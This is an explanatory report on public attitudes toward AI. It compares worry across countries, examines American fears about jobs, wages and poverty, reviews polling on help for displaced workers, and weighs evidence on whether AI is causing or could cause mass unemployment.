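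Worry also depends on how AI is used. In the 29-country survey, about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many human jobs, 57% were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable about a robot operating on them. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on surgery. Japanese and South Korean adults were more comfortable with both the cars and the surgery. More than half of the people in both countries chose Pew's middle answer, possibly out of politeness or caution, but their comfort with these particular machines suggests that they really are calmer.

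### Income and growth

People in rich countries are somewhat more worried, but income explains little of the pattern. In Pew's 2025 data, the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer shrinks the gap to about four points. People in South Korea, Israel, Japan and Germany, all rich countries, are fairly calm, while people in Brazil, which is much poorer, are almost as worried as Americans. In the 29-country survey, people in the Philippines were the most worried on all three questions.

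Income may matter more for fears about work. In Pew's newest survey, people in high-income countries were more likely to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). This would make sense if AI mostly threatens office work, which is more common in rich countries.

As for growth, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* says that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks" across 30 countries. But outlooks are opinions, and people who are optimistic about the economy may simply be optimistic about AI too. Actual growth doesn't fit this pattern well in at least one pair of neighbours. Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024 while Poland's grew, yet Germans were less worried than Poles. For both income and growth, the evidence is only a correlation across countries, and not a strong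 one.

### Trust in one's own government

Trust in regulation is a better explanation. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI and the share who trusted their own country to regulate it is −0.51, so differences in trust could account for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Without Greece and India, the two extreme cases, the correlation weakens to −0.35. Australia and Canada don't fit the pattern because trust and concern are both high there, and Japan doesn't fit because both are low.

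In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of the concerned group. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across countries, because differences in national culture, wealth or survey method can't explain a gap between two groups of Greeks. It still doesn't show which attitude comes first, or whether both come from a general faith in institutions.

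Trust in whoever governs plausibly changes how people feel about AI. The closest thing to a test of this over time is in the US, where concern shifted from Republicans to Democrats as the White House changed hands, though many other things changed with the administration. In spring 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI.

Low trust in the government to regulate AI can't be the whole reason Americans are worried. The United States ranks last for this trust in the Stanford index, at 31% against an average of 54%, but in Pew's survey five countries, including Japan, were less trusting.

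### Familiarity with AI

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, concern about AI tended to be higher where more people had heard a lot about it. If people feared AI because it was unfamiliar, we would expect the reverse. The correlation is +0.36, or about +0.23 after leaving out people who gave no answer on the concern measure, and with so few countries, either figure could be chance. Gallup found a similar tendency and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

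Among individuals, however, those who have heard more about AI or spend more time online are often less worried. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, concern was far more common among people who go online less often (52%) than among those who are online almost constantly (20%).

Well-informed people may be keener on AI than their neighbours even if well-informed countries are more worried for some other reason, such as wealth. Awareness is closely tied to national income, with a correlation of 0.81, so comparisons between countries can't easily separate their effects. The results for individuals are better evidence about familiarity itself, but people who like a technology also read more about it. The Gallup result doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid.

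### Reluctance to criticise

Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, so the evidence on Chinese opinion comes from online polls. In Edelman's 2023 figures, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. China was also one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose going into 2026, while the global figure fell by three points (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Some Chinese respondents may be giving the safe answer, because the government promotes AI as a national project and people who doubt that an online survey is anonymous have a reason to sound positive.

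But people may report enthusiasm for AI without fearing the authorities. South Koreans and Israelis can criticise their governments freely, and they are among the calmest people in Pew's survey. Edelman's figures for India (77%) and Nigeria (76%), which both hold competitive elections, were even higher than China's, though the bias in online samples may inflate all three figures.

A pollster could use a list experiment to test whether people in China are reluctant to criticise their government. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I distrust my government's plans for AI". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, which the pollster can compare with the share who say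 so openly. Without such a test, this reluctance is a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion, and it has weaker support than any of the other explanations.

### Britain and its neighbours

Britons' views of AI are close to Americans' in one survey and about average in another. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with 50% across the 32 countries, and excite only 29%. These figures are close to the North American ones. On Pew's question, 39% of Britons were more concerned than excited, 11 points below the American figure, and the largest group (46%) felt both equally. Many nervous Britons probably belong to that middle group, which has reservations about AI but doesn't reject it.

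In Britain, 47% of women were worried about AI, compared with 32% of men. Worry was also more common among people aged 50 and over (46%) than among those under 35 (31%). Of Britons who were mainly concerned about AI, 47% trusted the UK to regulate it effectively, compared with 67% of those who were mainly excited.

Five years after the UK left the European Union, 56% of Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI, almost the same share as trusted their own country (57%). Far fewer trusted the United States (37%) or China (24%). These answers partly reflect people's general opinion of each power. Only 46% of Britons with a favourable view of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 63% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, the gap between people with favourable and unfavourable views of the party Alternative for Germany was twice as wide (43% and 78%).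 Within the EU, about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted it to regulate AI, but only about four in ten Italians and Greeks did.

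## What do people fear about jobs and poverty?

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only about three in ten workers worry about losing their own job to it. More people fear lower pay than losing their own job, and most doubt that AI's gains will reach everyone. Large majorities support help for workers if AI companies pay for it. Far fewer people are willing to pay for it themselves, although the clearest evidence for this dates from 2018.

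### Expectations for the country

The surveys below all asked whether AI will lead to fewer jobs. The first three used probability samples, while CBS News (2026) and YouGov (2026) used YouGov's opt-in panel.

| Survey in 2026 | Period in the question | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Earlier figure for "fewer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley, May | 10 years | 79% | – | – | 73% in 2025 |
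| Pew Research Center, June | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% | 64% in August 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | None | 70% | 7% | 18% | 56% in April 2025 |
| CBS News, May | None | 65% | 18% | 17% | – |
| YouGov, February | None | 63% | 7% | 12% | About the same in September 2025 |

Most of the 14-point rise in Quinnipiac's figure seems to come from people changing their minds, since the share expecting more jobs or no difference fell from 37% to 25%. By contrast, much of the rise on Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life came from people who had previously given no opinion.

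"Fewer jobs" could mean a slight decline or a collapse, but most Americans also agree with a stronger statement. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 68% agreed that AI would cause "widespread job losses" within ten years and 11% disagreed. The true figure may be lower because some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, but 26% agreed strongly.

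Young adults are no longer less pessimistic about jobs than most older people. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Gen Z adults (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer jobs, the highest share of any generation. Only CBS News found the under-30s least pessimistic, with 57% expecting fewer jobs and 21% expecting more. The other three polls deserve more trust because they used random samples, while CBS polled volunteers. Some of the young volunteers may have just clicked the first answer, since "increase" comes first in the published list. On another question in that poll, 13% of under-30s chose the first answer, compared with 3% to 5% of older groups.

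In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, 73% of American workers thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, according to a Gallup and Northeastern University survey cited in *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025). Experts still disagree about whether AI is destroying jobs or creating them.

### Workers' fears for their own jobs

Workers' fear of losing their own jobs to technology has doubled since 2017, while expectations for the country were already about as gloomy then as they are now. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers in August 2026 worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The 2017 figure was 13%, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary of Gallup's results by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

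Quinnipiac asked specifically about AI and found a similar rise, from 21% of workers in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. The March sample included 800 workers, so the nine-point change is unlikely to be due to chance.

Far fewer workers are very worried about their own jobs, with 10% telling Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and 48% that they were not concerned at all. In a separate Gallup poll in February, 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). If all of those workers were right, nearly a fifth of American jobs would disappear by early 2031.

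The polls differ on which age group of workers worries most. In Gallup's poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. In Quinnipiac's poll, working baby boomers were the most worried generation, at 35%, compared with 26% of Gen Z. Gallup asked about technology in general, which may explain part of the difference. Quinnipiac's samples for each generation were also small, with large margins of error.

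### Why so many expect losses and so few fear for themselves

If every American expected AI to eliminate one job in five, all of them would tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, and four in five could still consistently expect to keep their own. A large gap between these two answers therefore doesn't by itself show that people are fooling themselves.

Workers may be too optimistic about their own jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, said of the March results that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. To test for this kind of optimism, a pollster would have to ask each worker what share of jobs will disappear and how likely their own job is to be among them. If a representative group of workers expected 20% of jobs to disappear but on average gave their own job a 10% chance of disappearing,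 they would be too optimistic as a group. The surveys described here don't ask both questions.

People seem able to imagine AI harming them, at least through their pay. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people from online panels for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Of these, 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages "for people like you", nearly as many as the 77% who were concerned about entire industries disappearing.

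The gap might also arise because people think further ahead about the country than about their own job, perhaps 20 years rather than two. Quinnipiac gave no period in either question, so its wording didn't create the gap, though respondents may still have had different periods in mind. Longer periods also don't seem to produce gloomier forecasts, since the 10-year question in the table drew more pessimism than the 20-year one.

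News reports of layoffs could also make people pessimistic about the country even if their own workplace has had none. But some people have more direct evidence: *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. None of the polls here compares people who follow stories about layoffs with similar people who don't, which would be needed to isolate the effect of news.

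The remaining explanation is that people rightly expect some kinds of work to suffer more losses than others. If so, worry should be greatest in jobs where AI can do most of the work. Quinnipiac's figures, in the table below, allow a rough check. The first column covers all adults in the generation and income groups, and the other two cover only workers.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Worried about own job | Use AI at work |
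|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% | 49% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% | 18% |
| Gen Z | 81% | 26% | 21% |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% | 37% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 30% | 11% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 63% | 21% | 62% |

Blue-collar workers are as pessimistic about the country as white-collar workers but less worried about themselves, which makes sense if they think chatbots can't do manual work. Responses to Gallup's question over time fit this explanation. Worry rose by seven points between 2021 and 2023, when chatbots that could write and analyse text came into wide use. HR Dive, a trade news site, reports that the rise came mainly from college-educated workers, whose figure went from 8% to 20%.

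Income fits the pattern less well. Workers in the richest households use AI most and worry least, perhaps because they can better afford to lose a job or expect to direct the machines. Gen Z has the gloomiest view of the labour market but worries less than average about current jobs. Many may be less afraid of losing the job they have than of never getting the one they trained for. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 79% were concerned about young people finding fewer openings because of AI.

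There is some evidence that workers judge their own exposure to AI sensibly. The polls can't separate people's optimism about themselves from the effect of news, and more than one of these causes could operate at once.

### Fear of poverty

A worker who loses a job may not become poor if they have savings and find another job within a month. People who keep their jobs can still become poor if their pay falls behind prices. Pollsters ask about poverty much less often than about jobs, and their closest questions are about pay, benefits and household finances.

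The share of people who fear lower wages (72%) is more than twice the share of workers who fear for their own job in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. The two kinds of poll differ in sample and wording, so the exact ratio means little, but pay clearly worries many people who don't expect AI to replace them. According to Sputnik, more workers in Gallup's August poll worried about cuts to their benefits (33%) than about technology (27%) or being laid off (24%). In the United States, those benefits often include the family's health insurance.

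Much of this insecurity has little to do with AI. When Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,265 people in December 2025, 61% said their life had become less affordable over the past year, and only 25% ticked a box saying they were confident about their financial future. People in that position have good reason to fear anything that might cost them a pay cheque.

The firm's March poll found 56% concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% concerned about such a loss for any reason. As with the earlier questions about nuclear war and human extinction, naming a cause seems to raise the worry. The 56% is better read as a sign of general unease than as the share of people who expect a layoff in the family.

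Low-paid workers have the most reason to fear poverty and have so far gained least from AI at work. In a Quinnipiac poll, 14% of workers in households with incomes below $50,000 were very concerned about their job, compared with 6% in households above $200,000. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that employees who use AI at work credit it with gains in speed and creativity, but that these users are more likely to hold good jobs already.

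### Who people think will gain

In the CBS News poll, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought the companies were seeking scientific and medical advances. Even among Republicans, 71% thought the companies wanted to replace workers.

Leaders' reassurances about AI don't persuade most people. Only 36% told Blue Rose Research that they trusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will create prosperity for everyone, and 26% trusted them when they say it won't cause widespread job losses. This may partly reflect distrust of leaders rather than of AI. In the December survey, 64% said that things in America "are rigged for the elite", a complaint that long predates chatbots.

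Many people expect AI to speed up economic growth, and many doubt that it will create more jobs. The polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for Axios in October 2026. Berkowitz reports that people who expected AI to speed up growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, while those who doubted that it would create more jobs led by 30 points. The published figures don't show how many people hold both views. The contrast in these results is between output and employment. Berkowitz reads it as one between AI's collective effects and its effects on individuals, but the number of jobs is a collective matter too. If AI sped up growth without creating more jobs, more of the country's income would probably go to the owners of companies and less to the people who work for them.

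Some people make this connection unprompted. For *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), Change Research, which polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked voters in February how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered raised job losses or the concentration of wealth, more than raised any other theme. One Democratic woman expected AI to increase the fortunes of the wealthy "while the bottom half sinks lower". One in five is far below the shares in the earlier table, but people who aren't given a list of answers mention only what comes to mind first.

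In April, Change Research asked what people should do to earn a living if AI does more of the work. The most common answers in *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) were care work, teaching and other jobs built on human contact, while Republicans favoured the skilled trades. One Republican woman was unconvinced and asked, "Are we all supposed to be landscapers?" People across party lines worried about who gets the money. Another Republican woman wrote that the savings from AI "cannot be allowed to concentrate in a few hands".

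### What people want done for workers

Polls on help for workers give very different figures for similar policies, depending largely on how the question is asked. Most come from organisations with a view on the issue. Data for Progress is a progressive polling group. CSAIP promotes policies to spread the gains from AI, and its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a survey it commissioned from Blue Rose Research. The table also includes a 2018 Gallup survey and a commercial poll, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

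| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Judge each programme separately, with a tax on AI companies paying for it | Retraining 74%, job creation 74%, unemployment insurance 70%, basic income 59% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Choose one priority | New jobs 54%, direct income support 17%, no intervention 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Tick every policy they would ask for | Payments to all from a tax on AI 40%, free retraining 37%, easier unemployment benefits 36% |
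| CSAIP, August 2026 | Support or oppose after reading short arguments on both sides | More support than opposition for 61 of 79 policies |
| Gallup, 2018 | Support or oppose a basic income for workers displaced by AI | 48% support, 52% oppose |

Income support looks popular in the first poll and unpopular in the second because the second made respondents choose. People can want both income support and help finding work, and a laid-off worker usually needs money while looking for a job. Jobs and training generally rank ahead of a basic income (a regular payment from the state with no duty to work), and this order is more consistent across polls than the percentages. The 60% who didn't choose payments from an AI tax in Verasight's poll don't necessarily oppose them. They may just care more about another option, and only 9% of respondents chose "do nothing".

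The preference for jobs over money also appears in a separate Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people, which asked about a world where machines do almost all paid work. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (Ramamurti) reports that people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income and that most thought jobs provide dignity and purpose. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards a basic income. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026) objects to the premise of such polls that unemployment caused by AI needs new policies. It argues that unemployment insurance already exists and need not depend on whether someone lost their job because of AI or a recession.

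In the 2018 Gallup survey, 48% of adults supported a basic income, but only 46% of those supporters were willing to pay higher personal taxes for it, while 80% wanted companies to pay more. About 22% of all adults therefore both supported the programme and were willing to help fund it. Opinion may have changed since then, but newer polls give little sign of whether it has, because they mostly name AI companies or the very rich as the ones who will pay.

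Even the questions that mention a sacrifice tend to place it on someone other than the respondent. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping displaced workers, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, even if companies profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. But they would give up little by limiting somebody else's profits, and the other option included job losses. A fairer question would mention that a tax on AI might raise prices or reduce the value of people's pensions.

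ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) dismisses the whole Blue Rose report as Democratic messaging. The think tank, which generally favours rapid adoption of new technology, has a point about the report's purpose, since the report ends by ranking campaign videos by how much they raise support for Democrats. But Trump voters also chose new jobs over income support, by 51% to 13%, and preferred helping workers to encouraging innovation, by 50% to 24%. Slanted wording probably inflates those leads, but it seems unlikely to explain them entirely.

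CSAIP's survey is a tougher test because respondents read an objection to each policy before answering. They could not answer "undecided", so a 15-point lead means roughly 57% to 42%. Of the 79 policies, 48 led by at least that much, and a dozen led by 40 points or more (70% to 30%). Policies on training and the labour market did best. Taxes and shared ownership did less well, which suggests some caution about the July result in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), where 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public wealth fund. Hardly anyone has heard arguments against that idea yet, and even CSAIP's one-sentence objections are much milder than a real campaign against a policy.

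In these polls, the closest proposal to a limit on AI-related layoffs is making companies pay for them. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 55% agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24% preferred to let them profit as the market allows. The question combined a cap on profits with payment for lost jobs, so the result can't show which of the two people wanted.

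Majorities want help for displaced workers even though most workers don't expect to need it. Concern about work in general may be one reason. Churchill and colleagues surveyed 1,035 people in Australia and compared their beliefs about how technology will affect work in general with their support for different policies. People who expected it to replace jobs were more likely to support a basic income, taxes on technology companies, and education and training, though not limits on working hours. This is only a correlation, and it may not hold for Americans. Still, people who feel safe in their own jobs can want protection for others, so pollsters who measure only personal fear will probably underestimate support for such protection.

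## Is AI causing mass unemployment, and could it?

AI is not causing mass unemployment in the United States. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, and layoffs were rare by historical standards. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which the evidence does not yet support, though they may turn out to be right. Employers have been hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI does well, and AI is probably one of the reasons. AI could still cause mass unemployment if it took over work faster than people could change jobs, or if it could also do the new work that usually appears after automation.

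### How automation changes the demand for workers

Economists often study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. A clerk who handles insurance claims reads forms, looks up policies, judges whether a story is plausible and phones customers, and software may be able to do some of these tasks but not others. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a widely used model of this kind, in which people do some of the economy's tasks and capital (machines and software) does the rest. New technology changes the demand for workers in three ways:

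1. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. It always reduces the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to the owners of capital.
2. Higher productivity raises demand. Firms automate a task to save money, and the savings let customers buy more of the product or spend more on other things. Some of that extra output requires human work.
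3. New tasks bring workers back. Computers destroyed a lot of typing and filing work but created jobs for programmers and network engineers. New tasks that people do better than machines raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

How automation affects workers depends largely on how much money it saves. Suppose a clerk costs $100 to process a batch of claims. If software does the same work for $95, the clerk loses $100 of work and the economy saves only $5. If the software costs $10, the clerk loses just as much, but the economy saves $90 that can pay for work elsewhere. Workers therefore have most to fear from mediocre automation, which is good enough to replace them but saves too little to pay for much other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that automation "may reduce labor demand even as it raises productivity".

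Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share, so total demand for labour falls if the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. If the share falls by a fraction d, output has to rise by at least d ÷ (1 − d) to keep total wages from falling. A 10% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 54%, requires about 11% more output, and a 50% fall requires output to double.

Total wages can fall without unemployment rising, because employers may keep everyone on at lower pay. But minimum wages, contracts and workers' resistance to pay cuts limit how far pay can fall, so some of the loss comes from there being fewer jobs.

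New tasks may also arrive too slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks appeared, and productivity growth slowed.

### How a richer country could have more poor people

The table applies this arithmetic to an imaginary economy whose output starts at 100, in constant prices. Workers initially receive 60% of output, and this labour share halves in both scenarios.

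| | Before | Output doubles | Output rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Income of capital owners | 40 | 140 | 105 |

If the labour share of income halves while output doubles, total wages stay the same. If output rises by only 50%, total wages fall by a quarter, even though the country as a whole is richer. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because a fall that large in the labour share would go far beyond anything in modern American history.

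Total wages don't determine who becomes poor. If ten people earn 6 each, the total is 60. If four of them lose their jobs and the other six get a raise to 10, the total is still 60, but four people have no pay.

The effect on workers also depends on who owns the capital. In the worse scenario, capital owners gain 65 while workers lose 15. If every worker owned an equal share of the capital, the average worker would be much better off. But the richest tenth of American households own the great majority of company shares, so most workers would get little of the gain.

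The government could close the gap with taxes and benefits. A tax of about 14% on capital income (15 out of 105) would raise enough to replace all the lost wages, assuming it didn't drive investment away. If AI makes a country richer and poverty still spreads, the cause will be how people divide the gains, because the country will have more than enough for everyone.

### The case for mass unemployment

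The best-known forecast of mass unemployment came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he predicted that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

Amodei has since argued, more hopefully, that if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10% of the job". But for the same number of people to stay busy on the remaining tenth, customers would have to want ten times as much of the product. That might happen with software, but probably not with tax returns.

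Anthropic still treats large job losses as possible. In September 2026 it outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, describes a possible loss of that size over four years.

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement warned that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the task model, signed it. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the statement and is on leave at Anthropic, argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but "AI may give us only a few years".

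The statement calls for preparation but doesn't forecast mass unemployment. It lists large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, so an economist could sign it without expecting net job losses. When The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Still, economists now take the threat to jobs seriously. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) describes their earlier attitude as scepticism "bordering on dismissiveness".

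### The case against

Earlier alarms about machines and jobs have a poor record. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines they blamed for lost work and lower pay. In 1964, a group of American academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that automation would soon break the link between work and income. A national commission concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. By 1969, US unemployment had fallen to 3.5%.

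Newer predictions have done badly too. An Anthropic study, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

The historical record is less reassuring for workers whose skills machines replace. The Luddites were largely right about the future of their own trades, even though Britain gained far more jobs than it lost in the nineteenth century. Hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed, and for decades British wages rose much more slowly than output.

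Some sceptics think AI will change jobs more than it removes them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people spend more time checking and supervising as AI does more of the core task. The political writer Richard Hanania says managers also keep staff for reasons other than output, such as having someone to share the blame. Habits like these could delay layoffs for years, but they would probably weaken if competitors could do the same work with far fewer people.

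Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has found slower wage growth but no sign of job losses so far in the occupations that use AI most. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) identified these occupations from records of conversations with Claude and compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the high-use occupations, they detected no effect on employment after 2023, but real wage growth fell by 6.7%. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

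If the result is right, AI is already making some low-paid people poorer without putting them out of work. But pay for the lowest-paid workers rose unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022 and then more slowly, so some of the apparent effect of AI in a before-and-after comparison could be due to that slowdown.

### Where the historical analogy could fail

Jobs recovered after earlier waves of automation largely because people were better than machines at the new tasks. As Acemoglu and Restrepo write, the history of technology "is not only about the displacement of human labor". People had to repair power looms and decide what spreadsheet results meant for a business. If AI could learn most new tasks as soon as they appeared, those tasks would go to AI instead of workers. Displacement would continue, offset by little except higher productivity, and labour's share of income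 would keep falling.

Horses show what can happen when no new tasks appear. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because engines took over hauling and ploughing and nobody found other work for that many animals.

People would still have some advantages. Computing power is limited, so firms might reserve AI for the most valuable tasks and leave others to people. But no employer would pay a person much more than the cost of an AI system that did the same job equally well. If AI could do an hour of a person's work for $2, the wage for that work would have to be close to $2 an hour, and many people couldn't live on it. Manual work would last until robots became cheap and capable enough to do it. Some customers would also pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician, though it is hard to say how many jobs that preference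 could support. People could also vote for policies that give them a share of the gains from AI.

The disagreement about mass unemployment is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do, and how soon. Low unemployment today can't settle it, because the argument is about systems more capable than those employers have had time to adopt.

### The job market in late 2026

The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate still fell to 4% because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. The official rate counts only people looking for work, so it can miss those who have given up. But even if all 1 million were jobless and wanted work, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

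Few workers are losing their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of those on payrolls. Hiring was also slow, at 3.4% of payrolls, which makes it harder for anyone who needs a job to find one.

Companies have blamed few layoffs on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs, in its latest count, found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of a typical month's layoffs. The total could be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It could also greatly understate AI's effect, because it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

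The monthly figures also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May, about 40% of that month's total, and only 1,265 in October.

Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, using its own model, which tries to include slower hiring. Sarah Dong, a Goldman economist, wrote in December that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In August Goldman had described the impact as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs are among the most affected.

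AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, divides them into five groups, and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to June 2026.

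Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

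Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2%, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers are out of work. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so the gap amounts to roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample. It was caused by slower hiring, and layoffs of young workers in exposed jobs did not increase.

Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to improve their own work, which points towards AI in particular. The payroll study found little change in pay, in contrast to Edlich and Slok's finding, but it measured only base pay.

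Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while holding other characteristics constant. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points, in two samples of firms.

| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
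|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education removes at least half of the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. With all three factors held constant, the main estimate is −8.0, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, so education is less likely to be the whole explanation.

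*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives two more reasons for caution. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

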